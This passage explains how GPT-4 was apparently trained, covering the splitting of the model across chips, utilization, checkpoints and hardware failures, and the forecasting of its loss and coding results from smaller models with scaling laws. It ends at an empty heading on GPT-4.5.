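More electricity explains only part of the increase in computing. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the power of the Atlanta GPU building at about 300 megawatts, roughly 16 times their figure for Iowa. Getting 70 times the computing from 16 times the power implies about four times as much computing per watt.

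The links between GPUs have also improved. In a cluster that Microsoft built for OpenAI in 2025, each rack joins 72 GPUs by NVLink, compared with the usual eight in an A100 server. Each GPU has an 800-gigabit connection to other racks, four times the likely speed in the Iowa cluster.

Araujo and colleagues describe a training job on 75,000 GPUs, three times the number reported for GPT-4. They note that engineers have to start jobs of this size slowly, because switching on so many chips at once could destabilize the power grid.

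## Rebuilding the training software and keeping the run going

Training a model on thousands of chips requires software that divides the model and the text among them and keeps them all busy. The software also has to save the model regularly, restart after breakdowns and catch numerical errors before they do lasting damage. It was a large part of the training stack that OpenAI rebuilt in the two years before GPT-4's release. OpenAI has never published the code, so outsiders have to rely on general explanations by its staff, the leak about GPT-4, other companies' records and what OpenAI's engineers later said about GPT-4.5.

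### Splitting one model across thousands of chips

The closest thing to a manual is OpenAI's *Techniques for training large neural networks*, which Lilian Weng and Greg Brockman published on 9 June 2022, when GPT-4 was probably in the middle of training. They thanked Nikolas Tezak, the execution lead for GPT-4's pre-training, for his comments. The post explains the main ways to divide the work of training but doesn't mention GPT-4.

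| Method | What each chip gets | What the chips exchange | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Its own part of the batch and a full copy of the model | Corrections to the parameters, once per step | The whole model has to fit on one chip |
| Pipeline parallelism | A block of consecutive layers | The output of one block, which the next block needs | Chips wait for one another |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of the arithmetic inside each layer | Partial results, many times per step | The links between chips must be very fast |

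Large models need all three, mainly because of memory. In the usual method, each parameter takes up 16 bytes during training: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its correction, and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that steady the corrections. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would take 2.8 terabytes. That would fill 35 of the larger, 80-gigabyte A100s, leaving no room for the text being processed.

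The only reported layout for GPT-4 comes from the leak that Patel and Wong (2023) published behind a paywall in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. Others soon reposted it. According to one repost, *GPT-4 Tokens*, OpenAI split each layer among eight chips, the most that NVLink could join, and divided the layers into 15 blocks. One copy of the model therefore took 8 × 15 = 120 chips, or 15 servers. Dividing 25,000 chips by 120 gives about 208 copies, each working on its own part of every batch.

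The leak also put the model at about 1.8 trillion parameters, so it is possible to check whether such a copy would fit in memory. The parameters and their corrections would take 60 gigabytes on each of the 120 chips, which would fit on an 80-gigabyte A100 but not a 40-gigabyte one. The other 12 bytes per parameter would add 180 gigabytes per chip, far more than either could hold. But *GPT-4 Tokens* suggests that OpenAI probably used a method called ZeRO, which in its simplest form spreads this extra data over all the copies instead of repeating it in each one. With 208 copies, that would cut the 180 gigabytes to less than one. The leaked numbers are therefore consistent with each other, but a competent person inventing them would also have made them consistent.

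Fifteen blocks in a row create a different problem. The last block has nothing to do until the other 14 have processed something, and the first then has to wait for the corrections to come back. Engineers call this idle time a bubble. To shrink it, they cut each copy's share of the batch into small pieces, so that the first block can start on a new piece while later blocks are still handling the previous ones. In the simplest schedule,

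idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

where p is the number of blocks and m is the number of pieces. With 15 blocks and a single piece, the chips would be idle 93 percent of the time. With 35 pieces they would be idle 29 percent of the time, and with 140 pieces 9 percent.

The leak implies roughly 35 sequences for each of the 208 copies of the model, based on a batch of 60 million tokens by the end of training and sequences of about 8,000 tokens. OpenAI could have reduced the waiting by giving each group of chips several separate blocks of layers, though this increases network traffic, according to its explainer. It hasn't disclosed whether it did. If it used the simple schedule, the chips would have spent more than a quarter of their time waiting, even without any breakdowns.

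### Utilization and Triton

Engineers measure all this waste with a single number, model FLOPs utilization (MFU), or utilization for short:

utilization = training compute the model requires / (number of chips × peak speed × time)

An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations per second in the number format usually used for training, so 25,000 of them could do about 6.7 × 10²³ a day. The leaked figure for training compute is 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have taken 32 days at peak speed. According to the leak, the actual run took 90 to 100 days, at a utilization of 32 to 36 percent.

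That percentage is almost exactly what the formula gives with the other leaked numbers. Someone may have calculated it from them, so it is weak as separate evidence. It also seems to be an average over the run's full calendar length, including any time when the machine was stopped. Published utilization figures usually cover only the time spent training, so they tend to be higher.

The leaked figure was ordinary for 2022, although *GPT-4 Tokens* describes it as extremely low. Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues at Google introduced the measure that year in *PaLM*, a paper about a language model of the same name. They calculated 21 percent for GPT-3, 30 percent for a model that Microsoft and Nvidia had trained on A100s, and 46 percent for PaLM itself. Nvidia reported 52 percent of peak speed in a test with a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s, but that figure includes arithmetic that the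 chips did twice to save memory. Without the repeated work, it falls to about 39 percent. The Information, citing a person who had seen an internal memo, reported much lower utilization, about 11 percent, at Elon Musk's xAI, which had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs.

Part of the remaining loss happens inside each chip. Each second, an 80-gigabyte A100 can read about a trillion numbers from its memory and do 312 trillion operations. To run at full speed, it has to do roughly 300 operations with every number it fetches. Multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of the work in a language model, can reach that ratio, but during many smaller operations the chip spends most of its time moving data.

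The usual solution is to fuse several operations into one small program, called a kernel, which fetches the data once, performs all the operations and writes back only the final result. For example, softmax, a common operation that turns a list of raw scores into probabilities, moves about four times as much data when run as separate steps as it does in a fused kernel. But writing kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, is slow specialist work, because the programmer has to decide which data goes into which part of the chip's memory and when.

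Triton makes this easier. Philippe Tillet began developing the language as a doctoral student, and OpenAI released the first full version in July 2021, early in the rebuilding. A programmer writes Python-like code that describes what to do with a block of data, and Triton's compiler works out most of the details of memory and timing. OpenAI said at the time that a program of fewer than 25 lines of Triton could multiply tables of numbers as fast as Nvidia's own library.

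OpenAI hasn't said how much of GPT-4 ran on Triton, but Tillet's place among the pre-training leads suggests that Triton was important. By the time of GPT-4.5, the team used mostly Triton kernels, with standard ones for operations that mattered little. Triton may have sped up development as much as training. A lab that wants to try an unusual model design needs kernels that no library contains, and an ordinary researcher has some chance of writing them in Triton.

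### Checkpoints and breakdowns

With data parallelism, the copies of the model wait for one another at every step, so if one chip fails, all 25,000 stop. The software therefore saves the state of the whole run to storage every so often, creating a checkpoint. After a breakdown, the engineers or an automatic system remove the faulty server, load the latest checkpoint onto the remaining and spare machines, and continue from there.

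Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* separates the cost into the time spent saving checkpoints, the progress lost since the last one, and the time needed to recover. Saving more often raises the first cost and lowers the second. If a save takes s minutes and a breakdown happens every F minutes on average, the best interval between saves is roughly

√(2 × s × F)

a rule that the computer scientist John Young published in 1974. Suppose that a save takes one minute and the machine breaks down every two hours. The best interval is then about 15 minutes, and saving and repeated work together cost about 13 percent of the time. If each recovery takes ten minutes, that is another 8 percent, so the machine loses about a fifth of its time even though everyone is doing the sensible thing.

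These inputs are made up, but a breakdown every two hours is realistic for a machine as large as the one reportedly used to train GPT-4. Meta has published the best records of such breakdowns.

In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model the same size as GPT-3, along with the logbook its engineers kept during training. Meta trained it on 992 A100s, a twenty-fifth of the number reported for GPT-4. Susan Zhang and colleagues reported in the accompanying paper that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and they estimated that there were more than 70 automatic restarts as well. Engineers removed more than 100 servers from service, although the run used only 124 at a time. They estimated in the logbook that uninterrupted training on 1,024 chips would have taken about 33 days.

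Besides the hardware problems, the loss several times shot up instead of falling, and the team had to go back to an earlier checkpoint and make each correction smaller. They also changed the method of calculating corrections in the middle of the run, but progress stalled and they changed it back. The logbook gives the impression of people keeping the run going by hand, so "babysitting", the word in OpenAI's credits, seems apt.

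Two years later Meta had automated most of this. It trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the Nvidia chips that came after the A100. The news report *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures* reports 419 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), adds that the run needed major intervention by engineers only three times and that the cluster still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training. Midday heat changed the training speed by 1 to 2 percent, and the cluster's power draw could jump by tens of megawatts when all the chips started or stopped together.

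Failures increase in proportion to the number of chips. Epoch AI uses a rate of one failure per 50,000 hours for a single H100, which matches Meta's count and may well come from it. At that rate, one chip would fail about once in nearly six years, 100 chips would have a failure about every three weeks, and 25,000 chips would have one every two hours, or more than 1,100 in 95 days.

At the rate implied by OPT-175B's restarts, though, OpenAI would have had to restart about every half hour. With ten-minute recoveries, it would have lost around half its time. To average 34 percent utilization over the whole run, it would then have needed nearly 70 percent while the machine was working, far above any of the published figures. So if the leaked numbers are roughly right, OpenAI's hardware must have been more reliable than Meta's was in 2021, or its software must have recovered in much less than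 ten minutes.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), Lablup's 73-day study of 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, treats hardware failures as routine even in a small, modern cluster. It also criticizes companies for publishing little about how their training clusters behave, a problem that applies to GPT-4 too.

### Errors that don't stop the run

Chips can also produce wrong answers without reporting an error, which is harder to notice than a crash. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Meta traced six of the 419 interruptions in Llama 3's training to it, and may have missed other cases.

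Checkpoints offer limited protection here. A wrong correction from one chip goes into the average, and then into all 208 copies of the model. The next checkpoint saves the damage. If nobody notices for a week, the only sure remedy is to restart from a week-old checkpoint. Good software therefore checks the results during training, for example by confirming that copies that should be identical are, or by repeating a calculation on a different chip. These checks also take time, so engineers can't run all of them at every step.

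Bugs in the code can be harder to find than faulty chips because every machine has the same bug, so comparing the copies won't reveal it. To notice that the loss is falling too slowly, engineers need a good idea of how fast it should fall. Predicting the loss from smaller models is useful partly because it gives them that estimate.

### GPT-3.5 as a test run

Many of these problems don't appear in small experiments, because a fault that occurs once in several thousand steps, or only when hundreds of servers exchange data at once, may never occur on a few dozen chips. OpenAI dealt with this by training GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of the new system. It reported that it had "found and fixed some bugs and improved our theoretical foundations" as a result.

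OpenAI didn't list the bugs. The theoretical improvements may have been about choosing training settings. In March 2022, four of the pre-training leads (Pachocki, Sidor, Farhi and Ryder) published a paper with Microsoft researchers on finding good settings with a small model and using them for a much larger one. The date fits GPT-4's development, but OpenAI has never said it used this method for the model.

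The rehearsal was expensive, but it produced GPT-3.5, which became the model behind ChatGPT. If OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 in early 2022 and started GPT-4 around May, the team had at most a few months to fix the problems the rehearsal had exposed. It probably started the main run with some of them still open. That was normal later on. Deciphr AI quotes a speaker in the GPT-4.5 discussion saying that OpenAI almost always starts a run with many unresolved issues and tries to make progress in spite of them.

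### "Unprecedentedly stable"

In its launch post, OpenAI described the GPT-4 run that followed as "(for us at least!) unprecedentedly stable". But *GPT-4 Tokens* reports "an absurd number of failures" that required restarts from checkpoints, and says these were part of the reason for the low utilization. Neither source is ideal evidence, because the launch post was a product announcement and *GPT-4 Tokens* is an anonymous leak.

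Both may be true, because a training run can be stable in the sense that the machine keeps working or in the sense that the model keeps learning smoothly. A crash followed by a clean restart delays the run, but the model continues from the same parameters and ends up about where it would have anyway, so a run could crash ten times a day and still have a smooth loss curve.

OpenAI seems to have been thinking mostly of the learning, because it added in the same sentence that GPT-4 was its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict ahead of time. An accurate prediction is decent evidence that nothing seriously disturbed the learning, but almost no evidence of how often the hardware broke. The words "for us at least" also limit the comparison to OpenAI's own earlier runs, which may have been very unstable.

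The leak could also be right about the failures and wrong about how much they mattered. The table shows how much time a 95-day run would have lost, depending on how close to full speed the chips ran when they were working. It uses the leaked figures for compute and chip count, which imply a run of 32 days at full speed.

| Utilization while running | Days of actual training needed | Days lost to interruptions |
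|---|---|---|
| 36% | 89 | 6 |
| 40% | 80 | 15 |
| 45% | 71 | 24 |
| 50% | 64 | 31 |

At 36 percent, OpenAI would have lost only 6 percent of the time to interruptions, less than the limit Meta gave for Llama 3, and most of the inefficiency would have come from pipeline bubbles, network traffic and memory. At 50 percent, failures and repairs would have taken up a third of the run, which could fairly be called "absurd". Something around 40 percent seems most likely, since Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3 and Nvidia's test comes to about 39. OpenAI would then have lost roughly two weeks, which is quite a lot, but a team whose previous runs had been worse could easily still call the run stable.

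OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its list of interruptions, the time lost to each, and the training speed between them, all of which it must have recorded. A full loss curve would show whether the learning was as smooth as the launch post implies, including any points where the team went back to an earlier checkpoint because the loss had jumped. PaLM's team reported about 20 such jumps in its run, but OpenAI has published no comparable count for GPT-4.

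### What broke next, in GPT-4.5

OpenAI was more open about GPT-4.5, which *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) presented as the company's largest model yet. In the discussion that April, the engineers talked at length about the bug whose cause most of the team had guessed wrong, and they didn't call the run unprecedentedly stable.

The run kept crashing because of a bug in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, the free software library that much of the AI industry uses. The crashes were rare, perhaps one in every hundred or thousand steps, and restarting from a checkpoint made the problem go away each time, so the team could easily have dismissed it. The team also had several other unexplained symptoms that seemed unrelated to each other. Before the bug was found, most people suspected something complicated in OpenAI's own code.

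According to a column by the Japanese company Timewell, the function accessed the wrong part of memory, but only with certain data and on a rarely used code path. GPT-4.5's data happened to trigger the error. OpenAI was calling the function only because this was one of the minor operations it hadn't written a Triton kernel for. An engineer found the line by reading the code. Deciphr AI quotes a speaker saying that the fix resolved all the outstanding bugs, despite their different symptoms.

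There is no evidence that GPT-4 had a similar undiscovered bug. But the known bug was in a basic and very widely used function, and it was found only because one team refused to put up with a rare crash.

GPT-4.5 also started slowly. At first, OpenAI's status tracker put completion about two years away. The estimate gradually fell to a reasonable length as engineers fixed problems and improved the software during training. Before the run, they had changed how the software managed the state of the training across several clusters.

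Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect, said that GPT-4.5 was at the limit of what the existing stack could handle. For another tenfold increase, Tootoonchian first wanted fault tolerance, so that the system could survive failures with less effort from its operators. In particular, the network should work around its own faults without affecting the training program. The network design that Tootoonchian later published with Araujo and colleagues is an attempt at this.

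By GPT-4.5, according to the same discussion, good training text was running short for some purposes, a limit that better software couldn't remove. After decades of getting more learning out of each computing operation, researchers now also had to get more out of each token. One speaker expected this to come from many small gains of 10 or 20 percent.

The breakdowns proved manageable. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI总裁*, a Chinese summary of Brockman's September 2026 interview with Thompson, reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. At Llama 3's failure rate, a machine of that size would break down about every half hour. Brockman called running it a real feat of engineering. Epoch AI calculates that a machine with a million GPUs would break down every three minutes, too often for the old routine of stopping everything and reloading a checkpoint. Someone in the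 GPT-4.5 discussion asked about a run on ten million GPUs and was told it would probably be only "semi-synchronous", with parts of the machine no longer waiting for all the others.

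## Predicting the result from small models

Developers usually find good training settings by training a small model many times with different settings and keeping the combination that works best. A hundred trials at GPT-4's full size, at about 95 days each, would have occupied the Iowa machine for 26 years. OpenAI therefore had to choose most of GPT-4's settings in advance, and it wanted some assurance that they would work before starting a training run that would take months.

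To predict how GPT-4 would perform, OpenAI trained a series of much smaller models by the same method, drew a curve through their results and extended it to GPT-4's size. The company said that building a system that "scales predictably" was a large focus of the project. It published two forecasts of this kind, one of GPT-4's loss and one of its success at writing short programs.

### The loss forecast

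For the loss, OpenAI used a scaling law with a constant term:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is again the loss, C the training compute and c the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Here b is negative, so the rest of the loss, aCᵇ, shrinks as compute grows. Researchers adjust a, b and c until the curve fits the losses of the small models as closely as possible. They can then put in a larger C to forecast the loss at that amount of compute.

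None of the small models used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If the leaked figures for the run are right, GPT-4's full training cluster could have trained the largest of them in about 14 minutes. According to the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main run started and used none of the run's partial results. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the predicted curve.

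OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which was not in the training text. The test text has to be new because a model can predict a memorized passage well without having learned anything general. New text is hard to find when the training collection covers much of the internet, but OpenAI knew its private code wasn't online. The company also had a lot of this code, which makes the measurement steadier.

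OpenAI's researchers still relied on this test two years later. One of them, quoted in *GPT-4.5*, called the internal code "still the best thing" for it. Staff joked that a model is its "monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

OpenAI's graph gives the loss in bits per word, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. GPT-4 ended at a little over 1 bit, so predicting the next word of OpenAI's code was on average only slightly harder for it than predicting a coin toss.

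### A worked example

OpenAI didn't publish a, b or c, so the table uses invented values to show how the method works. GPT-4's compute is 1, a = 0.2, b = −0.1 and c = 1. The middle column shows the losses from the formula. The right-hand column shows the losses from a curve without c that passes through the models at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

| Compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Loss, full formula | Loss, curve without c |
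|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 2.26 | 2.15 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10⁻² | 1.32 | 1.26 |
| 1 (GPT-4) | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.88 |

Suppose a team has trained only the first three models and knows none of the constants. Before rounding, the loss fell by 0.466 from the first model to the second and by 0.294 from the second to the third, so the second drop was 63 percent of the first. If each later drop is also 63 percent of the one before, the next two are 0.185 and 0.117, which lower the loss from 1.502 at 10⁻⁴ to 1.200 at GPT-4's compute. With three evenly spaced models, this calculation is equivalent to fitting the formula.

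A team that left out c would forecast a loss of 1.05 for GPT-4, and when the run finished at 1.20, the team would look for a bug that wasn't there. Without c, the formula implies that every hundredfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage, which is 16 percent between the two models on the curve. The true cuts get smaller, from 21 percent to 16, then 12, then 9, because compute reduces only the part of the loss above c, and that part becomes a smaller share of the total. At 100 times GPT-4's compute, the formula without c gives a loss below 1, which no model could reach.

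The same error appears with real models. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* is an interactive chart for Delphi, a family of models that the open research project Marin trained to study scaling. One setting leaves out the constant, and the resulting curve predicts too low a loss at very large compute. A slider removes the largest of the small models from the fit. As more are removed, the forecasts get worse and the fit eventually collapses.

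Small measurement errors also affect the forecast. In the invented example, rounding the three losses to two decimal places before the calculation changes the forecast from 1.20 to 1.18. OpenAI fitted its curve to more than three models, so such errors would partly have averaged out.

### Forecasting short programs

OpenAI's second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem comes with tests that a program either passes or fails, and a model's pass rate is the share of its attempts that pass. OpenAI fitted the formula

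−mean(log(pass rate)) = αC⁻ᵏ

to models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The left side is the average, over a group of problems, of the logarithm of the pass rate, with the sign reversed to make it positive. It is zero for a model that always succeeds, and it rises as the model fails more often. The constants α and k are positive, so the left side shrinks as compute grows. With GPT-4's compute again set to 1, invented values of α = 0.3 and k = 0.2 give a typical pass rate of 5 percent at 10⁻⁵, 30 percent at 10⁻³ and 74 percent for GPT-4.

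The logarithm makes the trend easier to see in weak models. If a program requires ten correct choices in a row, a model that gets each choice right half the time writes a working program only 0.1 percent of the time. At 80 percent per choice it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, 60 percent. On a graph of pass rates, the ability seems to appear suddenly. The negative logarithms of these rates are 6.9, 2.2 and 0.5, which show clear progress even between the first two models.

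A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and a very low one takes very many attempts to measure. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every small model in the fit had solved at least once. It left out the 15 hardest and divided the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began.

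The graph in the technical report shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that the other forecasts were almost as accurate, and that the main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

OpenAI didn't explain the miss. One possible reason is that the formula has no constant like c, so it implies that a model with enough compute would solve every problem every time. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a 2025 Apple paper, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues defend leaving out the constant because a perfect score is possible in principle, whereas perfect prediction of text is not. They also note that several popular tests contain ambiguous or wrongly marked questions, and offer a version of the formula with a maximum score below 100 percent. If a few of the easiest problems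 were badly worded, GPT-4 would have kept failing them some of the time. Occasional failures on nearly solved problems affect the measure a great deal, because a pass rate of 97 percent instead of 99 triples the negative logarithm.

How OpenAI sorted the problems might also have contributed. Some may have been put in the easiest group partly because the smaller models happened to do unusually well on them, which would have made the forecast too optimistic.

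The forecasts also use a different measure from GPT-4's published HumanEval score of 67.0 percent. The published score is an ordinary average over all the problems, including the 15 hardest. The forecasts are of an average of logarithms, which gives much more weight to problems the model rarely solves. If a model solves one problem every time and another 1 percent of the time, its ordinary average is 50.5 percent, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 10 percent.

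### A trend that reversed

OpenAI also published a case in which extending a trend would have failed badly. Hindsight Neglect is a set of questions about whether someone was right to accept a bet. Suppose a man accepts a bet with a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $10, and he wins. Accepting was still a mistake, because the bet loses $89 on average. The prompt begins with solved examples in which all the good bets won and all the bad ones lost, so a model can wrongly base its answer on the outcome.

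The task was a winner of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. OpenAI's graph compares five of its models in order of ability. Accuracy tended to fall from the first model to the fourth, GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right. Extrapolating from the first four models would have suggested that GPT-4 would do worst.

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google had recently found similar reversals in other models. They suggested that a medium-sized model may be good enough to pick up a misleading pattern but not to avoid following it. If so, a falling score could come just before a sudden improvement, but researchers couldn't predict from the falling score alone when the improvement would come, or whether it would come at all.

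### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A curve fitted to small models can usefully predict a large model's loss only if all the models are trained with suitable settings. The most important setting is the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the parameters. If a rate suits the small models but not the large one, the large model's final loss will be above the curve.

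With ordinary methods, the best learning rate depends on the model's width, roughly the number of values each layer passes to the next. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues showed this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) with a small image-recognition network. As they widened it from 256 units to 8,192, the best rate shifted by about a factor of ten. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest one, or made training break down.

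This happens because each unit adds up numbers from all the units in the layer before it. At the start of training the numbers are random and largely cancel out, so the sum of n of them grows only with √n. Training then changes many of them in a coordinated way, and the effect of these changes grows with n. The same small correction to each parameter can therefore disturb a layer of 8,192 units 32 times as much as a layer of 256.

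Lowering the learning rate for the whole model doesn't solve this, because some parts, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers, change by about the same amount whatever the width and would hardly learn at a lower rate. Yang and colleagues instead scale the starting values and learning rate of each kind of layer separately, in a scheme they call the Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP. In their simplest example, with one layer feeding another, the first layer's learning rate rises in proportion to the width and the second's falls in proportion to it. Every layer then changes at about the same speed in a narrow model and a wide one, and the best settings stay nearly the same. An engineer can therefore tune the settings on a small model, which is cheaper to train, and copy them to a large one.

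"Tensor Programs V" tested the method on a 6.7-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 family. A random search on a 40-million-parameter model, 168 times smaller, found the training settings, which were then reused on the large model. The search used 7 percent as much compute as pre-training the large model. The large model then beat the published 6.7-billion-parameter version on most tests and was comparable to one with twice as many parameters.

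This comparison is flawed, as the paper notes. The team retrained the original model as a check, but mistakenly gave it a different way of tracking word positions. The new model also kept breaking down because of numerical errors, so they trained it with more precise arithmetic than the old one. Its lower loss, 1.98 against 2.03 for the retrained original, therefore can't be credited entirely to better settings.

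An experiment with a translation model is more convincing. When the team used the ordinary method to copy settings from a model a quarter as wide, training broke down. With μP, the copied settings slightly outperformed those the team found by tuning the full-size model directly on the same tuning budget.

The method doesn't work well for settings that stop a model from memorizing a small training set, and the best starting values didn't carry over well to models with more layers. Yang and colleagues had a mathematical argument for changes in width, but only experiments for changes in depth, batch size and length of training.

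μP also helps with forecasting. When the team widened a small GPT-3-style model in steps from 256 to 32,768 units without changing the settings, wider models matched or beat narrower ones at almost every point in training. With ordinary scaling, a wider model can do worse than a narrower one, which makes it hard to draw a useful curve through the results.

μP would have suited GPT-4 well. Four of the model's pre-training leads co-wrote the μP paper, and another co-author, Igor Babuschkin, also worked on the model. OpenAI cites the paper in the technical report and wrote that it had developed "infrastructure and optimization" that behaved predictably at different scales. But it has never confirmed that it used μP for GPT-4. It could instead have measured the best learning rate at several small sizes and fitted a formula to the results. Still, it would be a little surprising if people who had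 just shown how to tune a small model and copy its settings to a larger one didn't use the idea for GPT-4.

### How much the forecasts prove

OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1 on its graphs, so readers can see that a small model used a ten-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4, but not how much either used. This hides the size of the run without weakening the test, because changing the unit of compute changes only the value of a.

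A more serious problem is that OpenAI gave no margin of error. It wrote that the loss forecast was highly accurate, but it didn't publish the predicted and actual values. A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. In the invented example, a healthy run would have needed only 56 percent of the compute to reach a loss 1 percent above the forecast. A run whose dot seems to lie on the line could therefore still have been rather inefficient.

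OpenAI also chose which forecasts to show. If it had wrongly forecast exam scores or the loss on other kinds of text, outsiders wouldn't know. In its favor, it disclosed two failures it could have left out, the missed forecast on the easiest programming problems and the Hindsight Neglect result, which it printed a page after its successes.

Other teams have since made loss forecasts in public. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the project published a forecast in advance for its largest Delphi model, which had 25 billion parameters. The final loss was within 0.2 percent of the forecast, which used 300 times less compute than the model's training. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, May 2026) reports a similar test with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The forecast loss was 2.252, and the actual loss was slightly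 lower. These results make OpenAI's loss forecast easier to believe, although OpenAI extrapolated over a range more than 30 times as wide as in the first Delphi forecast.

Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, researchers would not know what the model will be able to do. The loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and an important ability may affect very few of them. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a calculation, and that the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 1 percent to 100 percent. The model has learned to calculate, but its average loss falls by less than 0.0005. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about test results, which is that averages produce clean trends partly because they combine groups of text on which models improve at different rates.

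*Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions*, a post on LessWrong, reviews a forecast an outsider made in February 2023, before GPT-4's release. The forecast used scaling laws and the results of earlier models to predict that GPT-4 would score 79.4 percent on the multiple-choice test MMLU. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. The forecast was decent for someone with no access to OpenAI's data, but it missed about two-fifths of the improvement over GPT-3.5, which had scored 70.0 percent.

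The usual reply is that loss is still the best single guide available. Several research groups have found that models with the same pre-training loss tend to do about equally well on other tasks, even if they differ in size and amount of training text. OpenAI also acknowledged in its launch post that some abilities were still hard to predict, and that it was only "starting to develop methodology" to predict more interpretable measures. It called such forecasting an important and neglected part of safety, and said in the technical report that it planned to record forecasts for various abilities before future large training runs began.

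### Forecasting abilities since GPT-4

Later research suggests that HumanEval was a fairly favorable case for prediction. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, performance fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy to show a clear trend.

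They also found that a trend can depend on the text used to measure the loss. On a test of answering questions in conversation, one collection of training text looked better than another when they measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. OpenAI measured loss on its internal code. Loss on code is probably a good guide to HumanEval, but it may be a worse guide to a law exam.

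Krajewski and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Their formula is −log Q = A/Cᵅ, where Q is accuracy and A and α are constants for each benchmark. It is nearly the same as OpenAI's HumanEval formula, but uses the logarithm of the average score instead of the average of the logarithms. For multiple-choice tests, they first adjust the scores so that random guessing counts as zero.

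When they fitted the formula to smaller models and forecast larger ones, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. The error was 1.7 points for HumanEval and 5.6 for GSM-8K, the grade-school math test. Forecasting accuracy directly from compute also worked better than forecasting the loss and converting it into a score, because the two-step method adds the errors of both steps. But their largest models used only 6.7 times as much compute as the largest ones in the fit, while the gap in OpenAI's forecast was at least a thousandfold. They also excluded from the fit any model that scored less than 5 points above guessing.

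These results conflict less than they seem to. Lourie and colleagues counted how many tasks followed one simple relationship between loss and performance, while Krajewski and colleagues trained their own models under controlled conditions and forecast over a short range. A developer can probably use small models to forecast results on many standard tests, but should check each test first.

Some researchers have stopped looking for a single formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the training records of published models to teach a neural network how accuracy tends to develop. The network forecast accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard S-shaped curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) aims only to predict which of several models will do best on a task, by measuring how well each model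 predicts the steps of an expert's solution.

The hardest case is a task on which every small model scores zero, like the problems that OpenAI left out. In November 2026, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, proposed making such tasks easier by giving the models hints. They show a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or they let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. They then fit one formula to all the results:

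accuracy = σ(β₁ log₁₀C + β₂H + β₃)

Here H is the amount of help, σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the three β's are fitted constants. The full version also allows for a lowest and a highest possible score. In this formula, more help can make up for less compute. If β₂ were three times β₁, for example, raising H by 1 would improve accuracy as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the ordinary test.

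The hints reveal differences between models that would otherwise look equally bad. Without hints, the Delphi models score near zero on GSM-8K until they reach about 10²² FLOP. When given half the words of the solution, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upward scored above 7 percent. Using only models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP and help from a stronger model, the team forecast the score of a model with 10²³ FLOP to within 3 percentage points of its actual 25.9 percent. A standard scaling law's forecast was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, the method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

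This is the same thousandfold jump as in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, but without leaving out the tasks the small models couldn't do. The method requires worked solutions, and its best result also required a stronger model. That is not a problem for a math test, but someone worried about a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown would first have to write the test and its solutions.

### What happened with GPT-4.5

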